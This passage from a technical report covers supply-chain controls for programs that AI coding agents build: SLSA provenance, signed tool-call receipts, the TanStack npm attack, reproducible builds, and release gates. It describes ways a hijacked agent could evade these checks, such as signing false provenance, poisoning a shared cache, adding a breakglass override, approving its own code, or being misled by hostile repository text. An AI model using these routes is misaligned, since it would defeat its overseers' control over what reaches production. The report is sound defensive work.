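The summary gives the program's digest, the verifier, the policy it applied, whether the program passed, and which levels it reached. It can also count dependencies by level. In SLSA's example, a package reached Build Level 3, and of its thirteen dependencies, five were at Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1.

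A server that receives a summary has fewer things to check. It verifies the signature, matches the digest, confirms that the result is a pass at the required level, and checks that the summary is for the package it requested. If it skipped the last check, an attacker could send a different package that had its own genuine summary.

Summaries also let a company show customers that it has checked a program without revealing how its builds work. The drawback is that anyone relying on a summary must trust the verifier. If an agent can change the verifier's policy or start the verifier with a different one, the summary is no more reliable than the agent's own assurance. A server should therefore check which policy the verifier applied as well as who signed the summary.

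### Programs built in the agent's workspace

An agent can easily write provenance for a program it compiled itself. That provenance may well be accurate, and at Level 1 it could help a colleague find the right commit, but it proves little about the program's origin. A hijacked agent could compile one version of the source and name another. Even a well-behaved agent could name the wrong version if it forgot that it had edited a file since its last commit.

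A signature doesn't help if the agent can use the signing key. A build on a developer's laptop can't reach SLSA Level 2, which requires a hosted builder and excludes individual workstations.

A separate builder, like the one behind the release-signing service, gives much better evidence of how an artifact was built because it compiles the approved commit in a fresh environment and uses none of the programs in the agent's workspace.

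The agent still has some influence over the separate builder, because the builder runs the project's build steps and tests. A test that can write to the finished program can change it after the compiler has finished. SLSA suggests running tests in a separate environment that can't write to the output, which is sensible for any project and especially for one where an agent writes the tests.

The agent must not control the definition of the build either. On GitHub, a project can reach SLSA Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own. According to SLSA, this transfers trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. An agent that can edit both the billing program and the shared workflow could still alter the release.

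Some build services also let customers run builds on their own machines, called self-hosted runners. A company might use the agent's virtual machine as a runner because it already has the right tools. The provenance could then name a respected build service even though the build ran on a machine the agent controlled. If the runner helps produce the provenance, SLSA applies the level's requirements to the runner too, and the agent's machine would fail them.

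### Proposals to record what agents do

Several developers want to extend these records to the agent's own work. In *Proposal*, the GitHub user razashariff suggested four levels for agents, modelled on SLSA's. They range from an agent of unknown origin to one whose code, tools, model and settings all have Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project has marked the discussion as done, but version 1.2 of the specification has no levels for agents.

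Those levels would describe how someone built the agent. They would help a company check whether its copy of an agent is genuine, but a genuine agent can still write a harmful program.

A draft build type called agent-commit treats an agent's session as a build, the resulting commit as the artifact, and the software that hosts the agent as the builder. The provenance would record the model, the tools, the sandbox policy, and the network, file and process activity that the system observed during the session.

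That software would need to meet the same standard as other builders. A signing key in a secure chip isn't enough to bring an agent's host up to Level 3, though a few developers have suggested it could be. The chip would stop the agent from copying the key, but an ordinary laptop with such a chip would still lack the other things Level 3 requires: a hosted service, a fresh environment for each build, and provenance that the build steps can't falsify.

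tomjwxf (2026), in *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, proposed adding signed receipts for the agent's tool calls to this record:

1. The agent requests a tool call.
2. A supervisor hook, which is a small program in the agent's host software, intercepts the request and decides whether to allow it.
3. The hook signs a receipt for the decision with a key that the agent's process can't access.
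4. The provenance includes the digest and location of the receipts, but the builder doesn't vouch for their content.

The last step keeps the two signers separate because the builder records what it built, while only the hook records which requests it allowed. A verifier can fetch the receipts, check their digest and verify the hook's signature independently. The maintainer closed the proposal for a technical reason while preparing version 0.3 of the draft, and tomjwxf later wrote that this version included the idea.

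Two other projects use similar receipts. Microsoft's *Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts* describes a toolkit that signs a receipt for each tool call made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, and can also produce SLSA provenance. Each receipt includes a digest of the one before it, so inserting or deleting a receipt in the middle breaks the chain. Someone could still delete receipts from the end without breaking it. The agent-commit proposal guards against this by recording the number of receipts and the digests of the first and last.

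*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft that has not become a standard, places the signer in a proxy between the agent and its MCP tools. Its receipts contain the tool's name, the decision and the time, but leave out prompts and sensitive parameters. This protects private data, but an investigator who sees that the agent used a shell at 14:02 can't tell from the receipt whether it compiled the program or downloaded it. The proxy would probably also miss commands that the agent runs through a built-in tool instead of through MCP.

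### Whether the signer is independent of the agent

An assessor can judge how far to trust a signed record by checking that the agent cannot use the signing key freely, that it cannot change the signer's code or settings, and that the signer observes the event itself instead of accepting the agent's description of it.

| Who signs | What a hijacked agent could still do | What the record is worth |
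|---|---|---|
| The agent | Sign any statement, true or false | The agent's word |
| A hook running under the agent's own account | Perhaps read the key or change the hook's settings | Little more than the agent's word |
| A hook under a separate account, with locked settings | Do harm through a command that the hook allowed | Good evidence of which tool calls the hook allowed |
| A separate Level 3 builder | Submit harmful source code | Good evidence of the source and the build |

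The account the hook runs under matters more than the hook's position in the host software. If the hook and a test started by the agent both have the developer's access to files, the test may be able to read a key that the agent's main process can't. The team can check this by having a test try to read a dummy key stored in the same place, which is the same kind of probe it uses for a sandbox.

Even a properly isolated hook captures only the tool call, so a signed receipt for the poisoned script in the *AgentSpy* example would have been genuine. The agent-commit draft does better because it also records processes, files and connections from the operating system.

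Receipts help a team find out what happened during a session, and they can show that a policy was in force. To show where a program came from, the team still needs a build on a machine that the agent doesn't control. A team with limited time should set up this separate builder first.

### The TanStack compromise

The attack on TanStack in May 2026 is the best-known test of provenance so far. One of TanStack's packages, a navigation library for web applications, has 12.7 million weekly downloads. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the attackers published 84 malicious files, two versions of each of 42 packages, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May.

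TanStack had followed much of the usual advice. According to VentureBeat, all its maintainers used two-factor authentication, and it published signed provenance through short-lived identity tokens instead of a stored password. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own account, confirms that the attackers stole no npm tokens. They got in through three weaknesses in the automated workflows:

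1. An attacker submitted a proposed change from a copy of the repository. A workflow that measured the size of packages ran the attacker's code with permissions that belonged to the main repository.
2. That code put malicious files into a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. A maintainer later merged an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the files from the cache, and the malicious code inside them took the workflow's identity token from memory.

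The code then published the packages directly to npm, so it didn't matter that the workflow skipped its own publishing step when TanStack's tests failed. Nobody had altered the release workflow or merged malicious code into the main branch.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the malware exposed developers and build systems to credential theft. By one security company's count, it had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI within 48 hours.

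The malware also copied the settings files of the coding agents Claude Code and Kiro. These files can contain login details for outside services. It then added a command to the project's Claude Code settings so that the malware would run again whenever someone opened the project, even after they had uninstalled the package. A sandbox that protected the agent's configuration files, as NVIDIA recommends, could have blocked that change if the package was installed inside the sandbox.

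Besides OpenAI, the victims included the software company Grafana Labs, which faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. Grafana Labs hired the security firm Mandiant to check its findings.

### Whether the attestations were at Level 3

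All 84 files had valid provenance that, like their signatures, named the correct repository and workflow. VentureBeat reported that every malicious version had "a valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestation", and several other outlets made the same claim.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, because the builder doesn't have to isolate builds from each other or keep the signing identity away from the build steps. The attack depended on both weaknesses. A builder that met Level 3 would have kept the malicious files out of the release workflow's cache, which the project says would have blocked the attackers' route.

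At Level 3, the SLSA specification forbids one build from putting false entries in another build's cache. It also says that build provenance doesn't establish its own SLSA level. A verifier has to look up the builder on its own list of trusted builders, so an attestation can be called a "valid Level 3 attestation" only if somebody has assessed the builder at Level 3.

If npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, TanStack's users could not have protected themselves just by requiring Level 3, because that policy would have rejected the genuine TanStack releases along with the malicious ones. For the policy to work, the project would first have had to change its builder.

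Peyton Kennedy, a security researcher at Endor Labs, told VentureBeat that the important control was the scope of the identity token. TanStack had trusted its whole repository to publish, and Kennedy said that limiting this to one workflow on one branch was "a one-line configuration fix". But the malicious code was already running in the correct workflow on the correct branch, and VentureBeat acknowledged in the same article that this limit alone would not have stopped the attack. The job that publishes packages should also be the only one that can request the token, and should start in a clean environment with no shared cache.

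TanStack has since removed the kind of workflow that let the attackers in, and it has pinned the components of its other workflows to exact versions. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that only core maintainers can now change workflows and that TanStack has made its cache settings more cautious. The project considered refusing proposed changes from outsiders but worried that this would discourage future contributors.

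A company with coding agents has a similar problem inside its own repository. Automated workflows usually build and test each change an agent proposes before anyone has read it. If those workflows share a cache with the release workflow, a hijacked agent could attack the release in much the same way as the TanStack attackers did, without an outside account. The company should treat an agent's unreviewed branch like a stranger's change, and give it a separate cache and no access to release credentials.

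### Accurate records of harmful code

In the TanStack attack, the source was clean and the malware entered during the build. Level 3 addresses that kind of attack, but it gives no protection if a hijacked agent puts harmful code in an ordinary change to the billing program and a reviewer approves it. The builder would compile the approved commit, and the provenance would pass every check because every statement in it would be true.

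SLSA acknowledges that it does not address harmful code that looks harmless, or reviewers who approve changes without reading them. Agents could make the second problem worse by producing more code than people can review carefully. The Source Track can prove that two people approved a change, but not how long they looked at it or whether they understood it.

Other checks have to cover the program's behaviour. In the TanStack case, a security company's scanner flagged all 84 malicious files within six minutes of publication, while a provenance check would have flagged none. A team can have its scanner sign an attestation of the result and require that attestation alongside the provenance. This helps only against harmful code that the scanner can recognise.

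The TODO Group (2026), an association of open source offices, lists other information that existing records may not capture, including whether AI generated or changed an artifact, which model or agent took part, what instructions it had, and how much human review followed. The group has discussed an "AI bill of materials" to record these details. The Source Track already covers part of the information about human review.

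Knowing the model's name would rarely help a server decide whether to run the billing program, because the same model can write both good and harmful code. The information would be more useful after an incident. If a company finds that a released program steals data, it can use the program's digest to find the provenance, and the provenance to find the commit. If the commit also records the agent's session, the company can check everything else the agent wrote after reading the same hostile text.

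## Checking a build by repeating it

Even an isolated build service can be faulty or compromised, and its provenance may then be wrong. A company can check the service by building the same commit elsewhere and comparing the digests. The comparison is useful only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always give a bit-for-bit identical artifact. The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* requires that "any party" be able to repeat the build, so a build that gives consistent results only on its author's laptop doesn't qualify.

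### Why the same source can give different files

Build tools often copy details of their surroundings into the finished program, so repeated builds can differ. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes of these differences, and *Nix* (2026), a paper on the package manager of that name, adds parallel work and unordered data.

| What varies | How it changes the file | Usual repair |
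|---|---|---|
| Time | The program or archive records when the build ran | Use a fixed time, such as that of the commit |
| Folder | The compiler records the full path of each source file | Build in the same folder everywhere, or shorten the paths |
| File order | The build tool reads files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the list first |
| Archive details | The archive records each file's owner and date | Set them to fixed values |
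| Tools | A newer compiler or library produces different code | Pin every tool to an exact version and record it |
| Randomness | The compiler invents identifiers, or goes through unordered data in a random order | Fix the random seed and sort the data |
| Parallel work | The output depends on which task finishes first | Combine the results in a fixed order |
| Uninitialised memory | A build tool copies memory that it never set | Fix the bug |

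Timestamps cause the most trouble when repeating a build. Levsen's talk *reproduce.debian.net* (2026) lists "timestamps" six times among the common causes of differences between builds, before listing build paths. Many tools now read the variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which a team can set to the time of the commit. For tools that ignore it, WordDisk's *Reproducible build* suggests removing the timestamps afterwards or giving the tool a fake system time.

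Fixing a shared build tool can make thousands of packages reproducible. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Benedetti and colleagues tested 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems, changing the time, file order and other conditions between builds. Every package from npm and Rust's Cargo was identical across builds, because both tools write fixed values into their archives. The share of identical packages was 12.2% for PyPI, 2.1% for Maven and zero for RubyGems.

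A build that downloads files can stop being reproducible even if its source doesn't change. Reproducible Builds' May 2026 report describes conflicting results for `grep`, a standard search tool. Arch Linux's rebuilding service had reproduced the package, but another person's later attempt failed because the build fetches translations from a remote site. An agent that adds a download to a build should therefore record the digest of the file it expects.

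### Three machines build the same commit

Suppose the agent's virtual machine builds version 1.4 of the billing program from commit `7be2...`. Two rebuilders, which are build services on separate machines under separate administrators, build the same commit with the same pinned compiler. Neither uses any files from the agent's machine. The digests, which are invented for this example, begin:

```
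agent's machine   3fa8...
rebuilder A       b71c...
rebuilder B       e09d...
```

Three different digests don't prove that anyone tampered with the program. The team runs diffoscope, a tool that unpacks files and shows where they differ, and finds only build times and folder names. It fixes both and repeats the builds:

```
agent's machine   d25e...
rebuilder A       9c41...
rebuilder B       9c41...
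```

The rebuilders' versions now match, but diffoscope shows that the agent's version has an extra function. The agent may have edited a file and forgotten to commit the change, or something on its machine may have added the function. The team can release the rebuilders' version either way, but it should find out which happened before trusting the machine again.

| Result | What it suggests | What to do |
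|---|---|---|
| All three match | The program corresponds to the commit, unless the machines share a compromised tool | Approve the digest |
| The rebuilders match and the agent's machine differs | The agent's machine used different source or tools, or changed the result | Use the rebuilders' version and investigate the machine |
| One rebuilder matches the agent's machine and the other differs | One of the rebuilders may be faulty or compromised | Hold the release until somebody explains the difference |
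| All three differ | The build probably isn't reproducible | Repair the build, then compare again |

A majority vote would be unsafe in the third case, because an attacker who controls the agent's machine and one rebuilder would win it. Rebuilders also need to be independent in practice, because two that run in the same cloud account under the same administrator provide little more evidence than one.

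GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that investigating why two builds differ can be "nontrivial" even when the cause is a harmless timestamp. If a build regularly produces harmless differences, people will probably start ignoring them, so a team should make its build reliably reproducible before it blocks releases on a mismatch.

### Approving a digest before the program arrives

Reproducible builds make digest rules practical for an agent's releases, because the team can get each digest from the approved source instead of collecting it from the agent's machine:

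1. Reviewers approve a commit.
2. The rebuilders compile it and report the same digest.
3. The team adds that digest to the allowlist.
4. Any machine can now run a file with those exact bytes, even if the file came from the agent.

Unlike an ordinary digest rule, this rule also connects the file to source that people reviewed, and the company doesn't have to trust the machine the agent worked on.

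Like provenance, repeating the build would add little assurance about the 48 programs in the hypothetical day's log, because nobody reviewed their source. Rebuilding makes sense only for the few versions that the team wants to release.

For those versions, rebuilding adds protection that provenance doesn't provide. SLSA notes that independent rebuilders don't share the original pipeline's cache, so a clean rebuild would have differed from the poisoned TanStack packages, whose provenance was valid. But the rebuild has to finish before anyone installs the package, or it only helps with the investigation.

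The security project DevGuard already checks its builds this way. According to Reproducible Builds' June 2026 report, Bastin and Galowicz describe how DevGuard builds its container images on both GitHub and a GitLab server hosted by a German government platform, then compares the digests. They argue that matching digests protect against tampering better than provenance alone.

Rebuilding also reveals software that an agent used but did not declare. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini generate 300 projects, and only 68.3% ran in a clean environment with just the dependencies the agent had specified. Newer agents may do better, but a clean rebuilder will still catch an undeclared package because it won't be installed there.

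An agent can break a reproducible build with a harmless change, such as adding the build date to a start-up message. A team can catch this early by building each proposed change twice, with a different clock and folder each time. Reproducible Builds' July 2026 report mentions disorderfs, a file system that deliberately varies details such as file order to expose hidden assumptions during testing.

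### Having a language model repair the build

Repairing an unreproducible build seems a good job for a coding agent, because the agent can rebuild the program after each attempt and compare the digests. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) reports that Google's early experiments showed AI could help reproduce even very complex builds with limited human intervention, but it gives no success rate.

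*A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tested six models on a related task, repairing software packages that failed to build after a move to a different type of processor. The best success rate was 63.19% in one direction and 29.52% in the other. These were 2025 models, so the rates probably understate what current ones can do. The rates also don't measure how often a model could make a working build reproducible, which may be easier when two builds differ only by a timestamp.

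Matching digests aren't enough reason to accept a repair. An agent could save a finished program in the repository and have the build copy it. The build would then produce the same result every time, but not from the source code. Reviewers should check that the repair still compiles everything and removes only details that don't affect what the program does.

### Naming outputs by their inputs

Nix, a package manager, and Bazel, a build tool that Google developed, make it practical to track everything that goes into a build. They compute a digest from the inputs before the build runs. In simplified form:

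```
input digest = SHA-256(source, build steps, compiler, settings,
                       input digests of all dependencies)
```

Each dependency's digest covers its own inputs, so a change to any library or tool, even an indirect dependency, changes the package's digest. Nix normally puts this digest in the name of the folder where it stores the finished package. Bazel computes a similar digest for each step and uses it to look up earlier results in a cache. If the agent edits one source file, Bazel repeats only the steps that depend on that file.

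Nix and Bazel can run a build step in a sandbox that hides undeclared files, so a step that relies on something the agent installed by hand will usually fail. Nix is stricter by default, whereas Bazel may use whatever compiler is already on the machine unless the project pins one.

Input digests are useful for an allowlist because a team can approve a set of inputs in advance. But a digest of the inputs doesn't identify the finished file. Two machines can produce different files from identical inputs if the build involves randomness or one machine is compromised, so the allowlist must also check the output's digest or a trusted builder's signature.

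The same problem affects shared caches. SLSA recommends identifying cache entries by all of their inputs, but a hijacked agent that can upload results could still store a harmful program under the digest of approved inputs. The release build therefore needs a separate cache, even if it uses Nix or Bazel.

Nix has become steadily more reproducible. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that between 69% and 91% of packages were bit-for-bit reproducible in versions of the Nix package collection from 2017 to 2023. A single change fixed 3,052 packages. In the June report, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann put the rate at up to 93% in 2024. They note that the early rates were much lower even though Nix already tracked inputs in the same way, so tracking inputs alone isn't enough.

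### Debian's figures and policy

In May 2026, Debian became much stricter about reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now stops a new package that rebuilders can't reproduce from entering "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable release. It also stops updates to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are.

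Debian allows exceptions. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited maintainers to request one if they couldn't fix a package. According to Levsen, Debian isn't yet removing packages that were already unreproducible, and the release team plans to be "rather liberal" for the next release, codenamed forky.

Levsen's figures from 9 May compare rebuilt packages with the files that Debian distributes:

| Collection | Packages for ordinary PCs (amd64) | Packages for any processor |
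|---|---:|---:|
| forky, the next release | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| trixie, the current stable release | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The low rate for security updates comes from a small collection, in which only 15 source packages failed for amd64. Even so, a company that accepted only reproduced packages might have to delay an urgent fix or make an exception for it.

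Debian also runs a stress test that builds each package under deliberately different conditions. An undated Reproducible Builds page gives a reproducibility rate of 95.4% for forky on amd64. The test finds weaknesses in a build, but it can't reveal whether somebody tampered with a package Debian has already published. Detecting tampering requires rebuilding the published file.

A company could use Debian's results for the compilers and other fixed tools on an agent's machine. The June report describes a demonstration called repro-threshold, which installs a package only if enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it, and applies the same rule to every package it depends on. On one system Levsen describes, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible, so a company would probably need a short list of exceptions.

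### Phones, containers and secure hardware

Reproducibility varies widely across other collections. IzzyOnDroid, which distributes Android apps, had reproducible builds for two thirds of its apps in June 2026. The rate for container images is much lower. Reproducible Builds' February 2026 report summarises a study by Solarin of 2,000 GitHub projects with instructions for building a container image. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those were reproducible without special settings. Changing the build settings raised the rate to about 21%.

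A build that was once reproducible may not stay reproducible. In a study included in the July report, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical to the originals. Missing dependencies caused about three quarters of the failed builds. A company that might need to check an old release during an investigation should therefore keep copies of the compiler and every package the build used.

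Reproducibility is also rare in some software that depends on it for security. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 projects for secure enclaves, areas of a processor that can prove to a remote user which program they are running. The proof contains a digest, so the user needs a reproducible build to connect that digest to source code. Of the projects, 88 lacked public source code, a public reference to compare a build with, or both. Wilde and colleagues could reproduce only ten of the other 27, and they used information that wasn't public for three of those ten.

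### Rebuilding public packages

Google's OSS Rebuild tries to reproduce packages without any work by their maintainers. Suozzo describes the process:

1. The system works out from public information which source and build steps probably produced a package.
2. It rebuilds the package in a clean environment.
3. It removes harmless differences, such as how the archive compresses its files, from both versions and compares them.
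4. If they match, it publishes signed provenance for the original package and the instructions for repeating the build.

Google's OSS Rebuild began in 2025 with PyPI, npm and Rust packages, and Suozzo added RubyGems and Debian to the list in a 2026 talk. It covers only the most popular packages in each ecosystem, according to its project page.

The check works well against a common kind of hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a package with code that isn't in the public repository. The rebuilt version won't match the published one, so OSS Rebuild won't issue an attestation for it. But a missing attestation is weak evidence of an attack, because many genuine packages don't have one.

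In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tested OSS Rebuild on 10,449 releases of popular pure-Python packages. It rebuilt 5,908 of them (56.5%), and 1,131 of those (about 11% of all the releases) matched the published file byte for byte. Oracle's tool macaron rebuilt more, 68.0%, but a smaller share of its results were identical.

Most of the differences were in files that describe the package, in details such as the name and version of the build tool. Dietrich and White developed a tool that ignores specified harmless differences and records which rules it applied. Under these rules, 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's results were equivalent to the published package, counting only those for which the source also matched. Ignoring harmless differences makes rebuilding useful for many more packages, but each rule needs care because an attacker might hide something in what it ignores.

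Finding the right source is difficult too. For version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package, macaron chose the commit that started the release process. The project had updated the version number in a later commit, so macaron built version 1.5.1 without an error. A company can avoid this problem with its own software by giving the rebuilders the exact commit that reviewers approved.

A rebuild attestation is a useful addition to the automatic checks on an agent's packages, but requiring one for every package would block too much legitimate software. The company would approve the digest of the published file, since that is the file npm or PyPI will deliver.

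### When every rebuilder is wrong

Levsen points out in the slides that insecure software remains insecure even if its build is reproducible. Matching digests, like accurate provenance, therefore do not protect against harmful code that reviewers have approved.

All the rebuilders could also be using the same compromised compiler. *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open Source Ecosystems* traces concern about attacks on build tools to Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson explained how a compiler could hide such an attack even from someone who reads all the source code:

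1. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source looks clean, but the change is visible in the compiler's source.
2. The attacker makes the compiler recognise its own source as well, and add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, then restores the compiler's original source.

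The compiler's source is now clean, but the installed compiler still passes the attack on to each new version. Comparing digests won't help if the rebuilders all use a compiler descended from it, because they will get the same result. Giving each rebuilder a different compiler doesn't solve the problem directly either, because different compilers normally produce different bytes from the same source.

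David A. Wheeler's reply, which Wheeler set out in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, is called diverse double-compiling. It tests a suspect compiler with the help of another compiler, preferably one with a separate history:

```
X = the suspect compiler's source, compiled by the other compiler
Y = the suspect compiler's source, compiled by X
Compare Y with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.
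```

X's bytes will differ from the suspect compiler's, but X should behave the same way because both come from the same source. If the suspect compiler is honest, the two should produce identical files when they compile the same program. Wheeler's method uses the compiler's own source as that program. If the suspect compiler was built by compiling its own source with itself, Y should be an exact copy of the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's hidden changes, Y won't have them, so the two won't match.

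The test requires a deterministic compiler and the exact source and settings that produced it. The other compiler can be slow and have faults, as long as it compiles the source correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden attack. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read that source, and a mismatch may have a harmless cause, as with any rebuild.

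A related approach starts with so little existing software that people can inspect it. The February report describes pnut, a C compiler from Huberdeau's master's thesis that can build itself using readable source files and any standard Unix shell. GNU Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, builds its compilers up from a very small starting program. Reproducible Builds' January 2026 report says a student has brought this method to Nix.

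Programs other than compilers can also benefit from separate toolchains. b10c.me's *Matching Hashes* describes building Bitcoin Core, the main software for running Bitcoin, with Nix. The result had the same digest as the official release, which Bitcoin Core's developers build with Guix. The two toolchains have different packages, patches and starting points, so an attacker would probably have had to compromise both in the same way, or compromise something they share.

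Few companies will want to do diverse double-compiling for a billing program. They can instead take their compiler from a distribution whose packages several rebuilders have reproduced, and require a separate review whenever the agent proposes changing the compiler image. Each compiler version needs diverse double-compiling only once, so the compiler's maintainers can do it for everyone who uses it.

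## Deciding what may run in production

Of the 48 programs that the coding agent compiled in the hypothetical day's log, perhaps one will reach a customer. The release gate, the check that decides whether an artifact may run in production, can therefore be much stricter than an allowlist on the agent's machine. With so few programs to release, a team can require reviewed source, an isolated build and a matching rebuild for each, and refuse any program that lacks them.

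### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has long run a gate of this kind, called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), on Borg, the system that starts and manages programs across its data centres. A white paper on BAB (Google, 2019) presents it as protection against insider risk, which includes employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. A hijacked agent working through a developer's account closely resembles the second case.

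Google describes the process as it stood in May 2024:

1. An engineer proposes a change, and at least one other engineer has to approve it. The owners of the affected system must agree to any change to it.
2. A build service compiles the source in an isolated environment, away from the employee who requested the build. It signs provenance for the result.
3. The build service's output goes into a container image, and somebody asks Borg to start it under a service identity, which determines what data the program can reach.
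4. Borg's central controller has BAB compare the program with the policy for that identity. If the program passes, the controller issues the certificate it needs to prove its identity to other services. If it fails, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person asking has permission to deploy.
5. At least once a day, BAB checks the running programs again and notifies the owners of any that no longer meet the policy.

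By default, a policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source, that the source came from a specified place in its repository, and that the deployment settings went through the same review as the code. The settings need review because an agent that couldn't change a billing program could still do damage by starting it with a different database address.

Each policy belongs to an identity, so Google can let test and development jobs run with fewer controls as long as they have no access to sensitive data. An agent's experimental builds could run under the same conditions.

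In an emergency, an engineer can override the check with a flag and a written justification. BAB logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the identity.

Google acknowledges gaps in BAB. The company often can't apply the same review to every change outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. Human review before deployment also doesn't suit some work, such as rapid trial and error in machine learning, and Google uses other controls there.

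### The same check in a container cluster

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, an open-source system that grew out of ideas similar to Borg's. Before a Kubernetes cluster starts a pod (one or more containers that run together), a component called an admission controller can inspect the request. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a commercial version of this check and an open-source one, Kritis. Koch's *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) discusses two other tools that perform it, Gatekeeper and Kyverno. Such tools can allow or deny a request, warn about it, alter it or just record it.

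*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) recommends that the first enforced rule require a signature from the company's automated build system. That rule blocks images that developers built themselves, and it would also block an image from an agent's workspace. The company can then add rules for vulnerability scans and quality checks. If an attacker takes over the scanner, an image still has to satisfy the other rules.

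An admission controller can verify a signature and match it to an image. According to Koch, it doesn't normally reconstruct what a human approved or which tests the task required. Another system has to turn the review into a signed record before the image reaches the cluster.

Google Cloud's emergency override, called breakglass, is an annotation in the deployment request that lets a pod start even if its images violate the policy. The audit log records the annotation. An agent that writes deployment requests could add the annotation, so the team should restrict which accounts may use it.

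### One change at the gate

Suppose the agent writes version 1.5 of the billing program, which corrects how invoices round a discount. The team's policy for the production billing service might look like this:

| Required evidence | Who may provide it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approved the exact commit | The source control system | Refuse until two people have read that commit |
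| An isolated build produced the program from that commit | The build service | Refuse; start a proper build |
| A second build gave the same digest | A rebuilder with a different administrator | Hold the release until someone explains why |
| A scan found no known malware or serious vulnerability | The scanning service | Refuse; run the scan or fix the problem |
| The deployment settings match the approved commit | The gate, which compares them itself | Refuse; send the settings through review |

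Neither the agent nor the developer directing it can provide any of this evidence. The agent may still start the build, ask for the scan and request the deployment, because a request does not count as evidence at the gate.

The gate should accept each signing key for only one kind of evidence. Otherwise, someone who took over the scanner could use its key to sign a statement that two people had approved the code. Koch proposes this separation as a general rule, under which a unit test can never count as proof of human authority and an AI review can never count as proof of organisational independence.

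Now suppose two people approve the change, and the agent then notices a spelling mistake in an error message and pushes a correction. The build service compiles the newer commit. When the agent requests the deployment, the gate's record reads (with invented values):

```
request     billing 1.5, sha256 a47d...
build       pass      company build service, commit c31f...
rebuild     pass      same digest
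scan        pass      nothing found
settings    pass      match commit c31f...
review      missing   approvals cover commit 88e0...
decision    refused
```

The earlier approvals don't carry over to the newer commit, so the two reviewers read the one-line difference and approve it. The source control system issues a new record, and the next request succeeds without another build because the program hasn't changed.

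An emergency looks different. At two in the morning, version 1.5 begins charging some customers twice. The best response is usually to go back to version 1.4, which still has all its evidence and needs no override. Suppose that isn't possible because version 1.5 has already converted the stored invoices to a new format. The agent writes a fix, but only one engineer is awake to read it:

1. The engineer requests an emergency release of the fix, identified by its digest, and gives a reason. The agent's account can't make this kind of request.
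2. The gate waives the second approval and nothing else. The build, rebuild, scan and settings must still pass.
3. The program starts. The gate logs the digest, the source and the reason, and alerts the security team and the billing team.
4. The exception expires after 24 hours. If a second person has approved the fix by then, the evidence is complete. If not, the gate alerts both teams again and the billing team has to replace the program.

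This is narrower than breakglass, which can let an image run despite any violation. Koch likewise argues that an exception should cover one exact artifact and have an end date. A narrow exception also makes it less tempting to use the override to avoid a slow build or an inconvenient scan.

### Who may approve the agent's source

Machines can produce all the evidence in that policy except the human approvals, so the gate also depends on who approves the code and how carefully they read it.

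In its book on secure systems, Google describes code review as a form of multi-party authorisation, meaning that no one person can make a change alone. An agent that approves its own change defeats that purpose. So does a developer who asks an agent for code and then approves it as if a colleague had written it, because the same person controls both the writing and the approval. When a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked its agent, Copilot, for the change, so somebody else has to approve it.

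A repository that requires one approval will then accept an agent's change after one independent person approves it. The developer who requested the change may have read it too, but does not have to. A team that wants two people to have read the code should require two approvals. Two approvals also fit SLSA's Level 4, which counts only humans as reviewers.

Deciding whether a second agent may approve the first one's work is harder, and teams using GitHub now face that choice. In September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's approval can count toward the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. Before turning it on, a team should check whether Copilot could approve a change that Copilot's own coding agent wrote.

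An agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it are less independent than two people. They may run on the same model and miss the same errors. Both also read the same repository, so hostile text in a comment could mislead both. A fresh session may help the reviewer avoid the first agent's assumptions, but the same company account may still control both agents.

### Whether people can read it all

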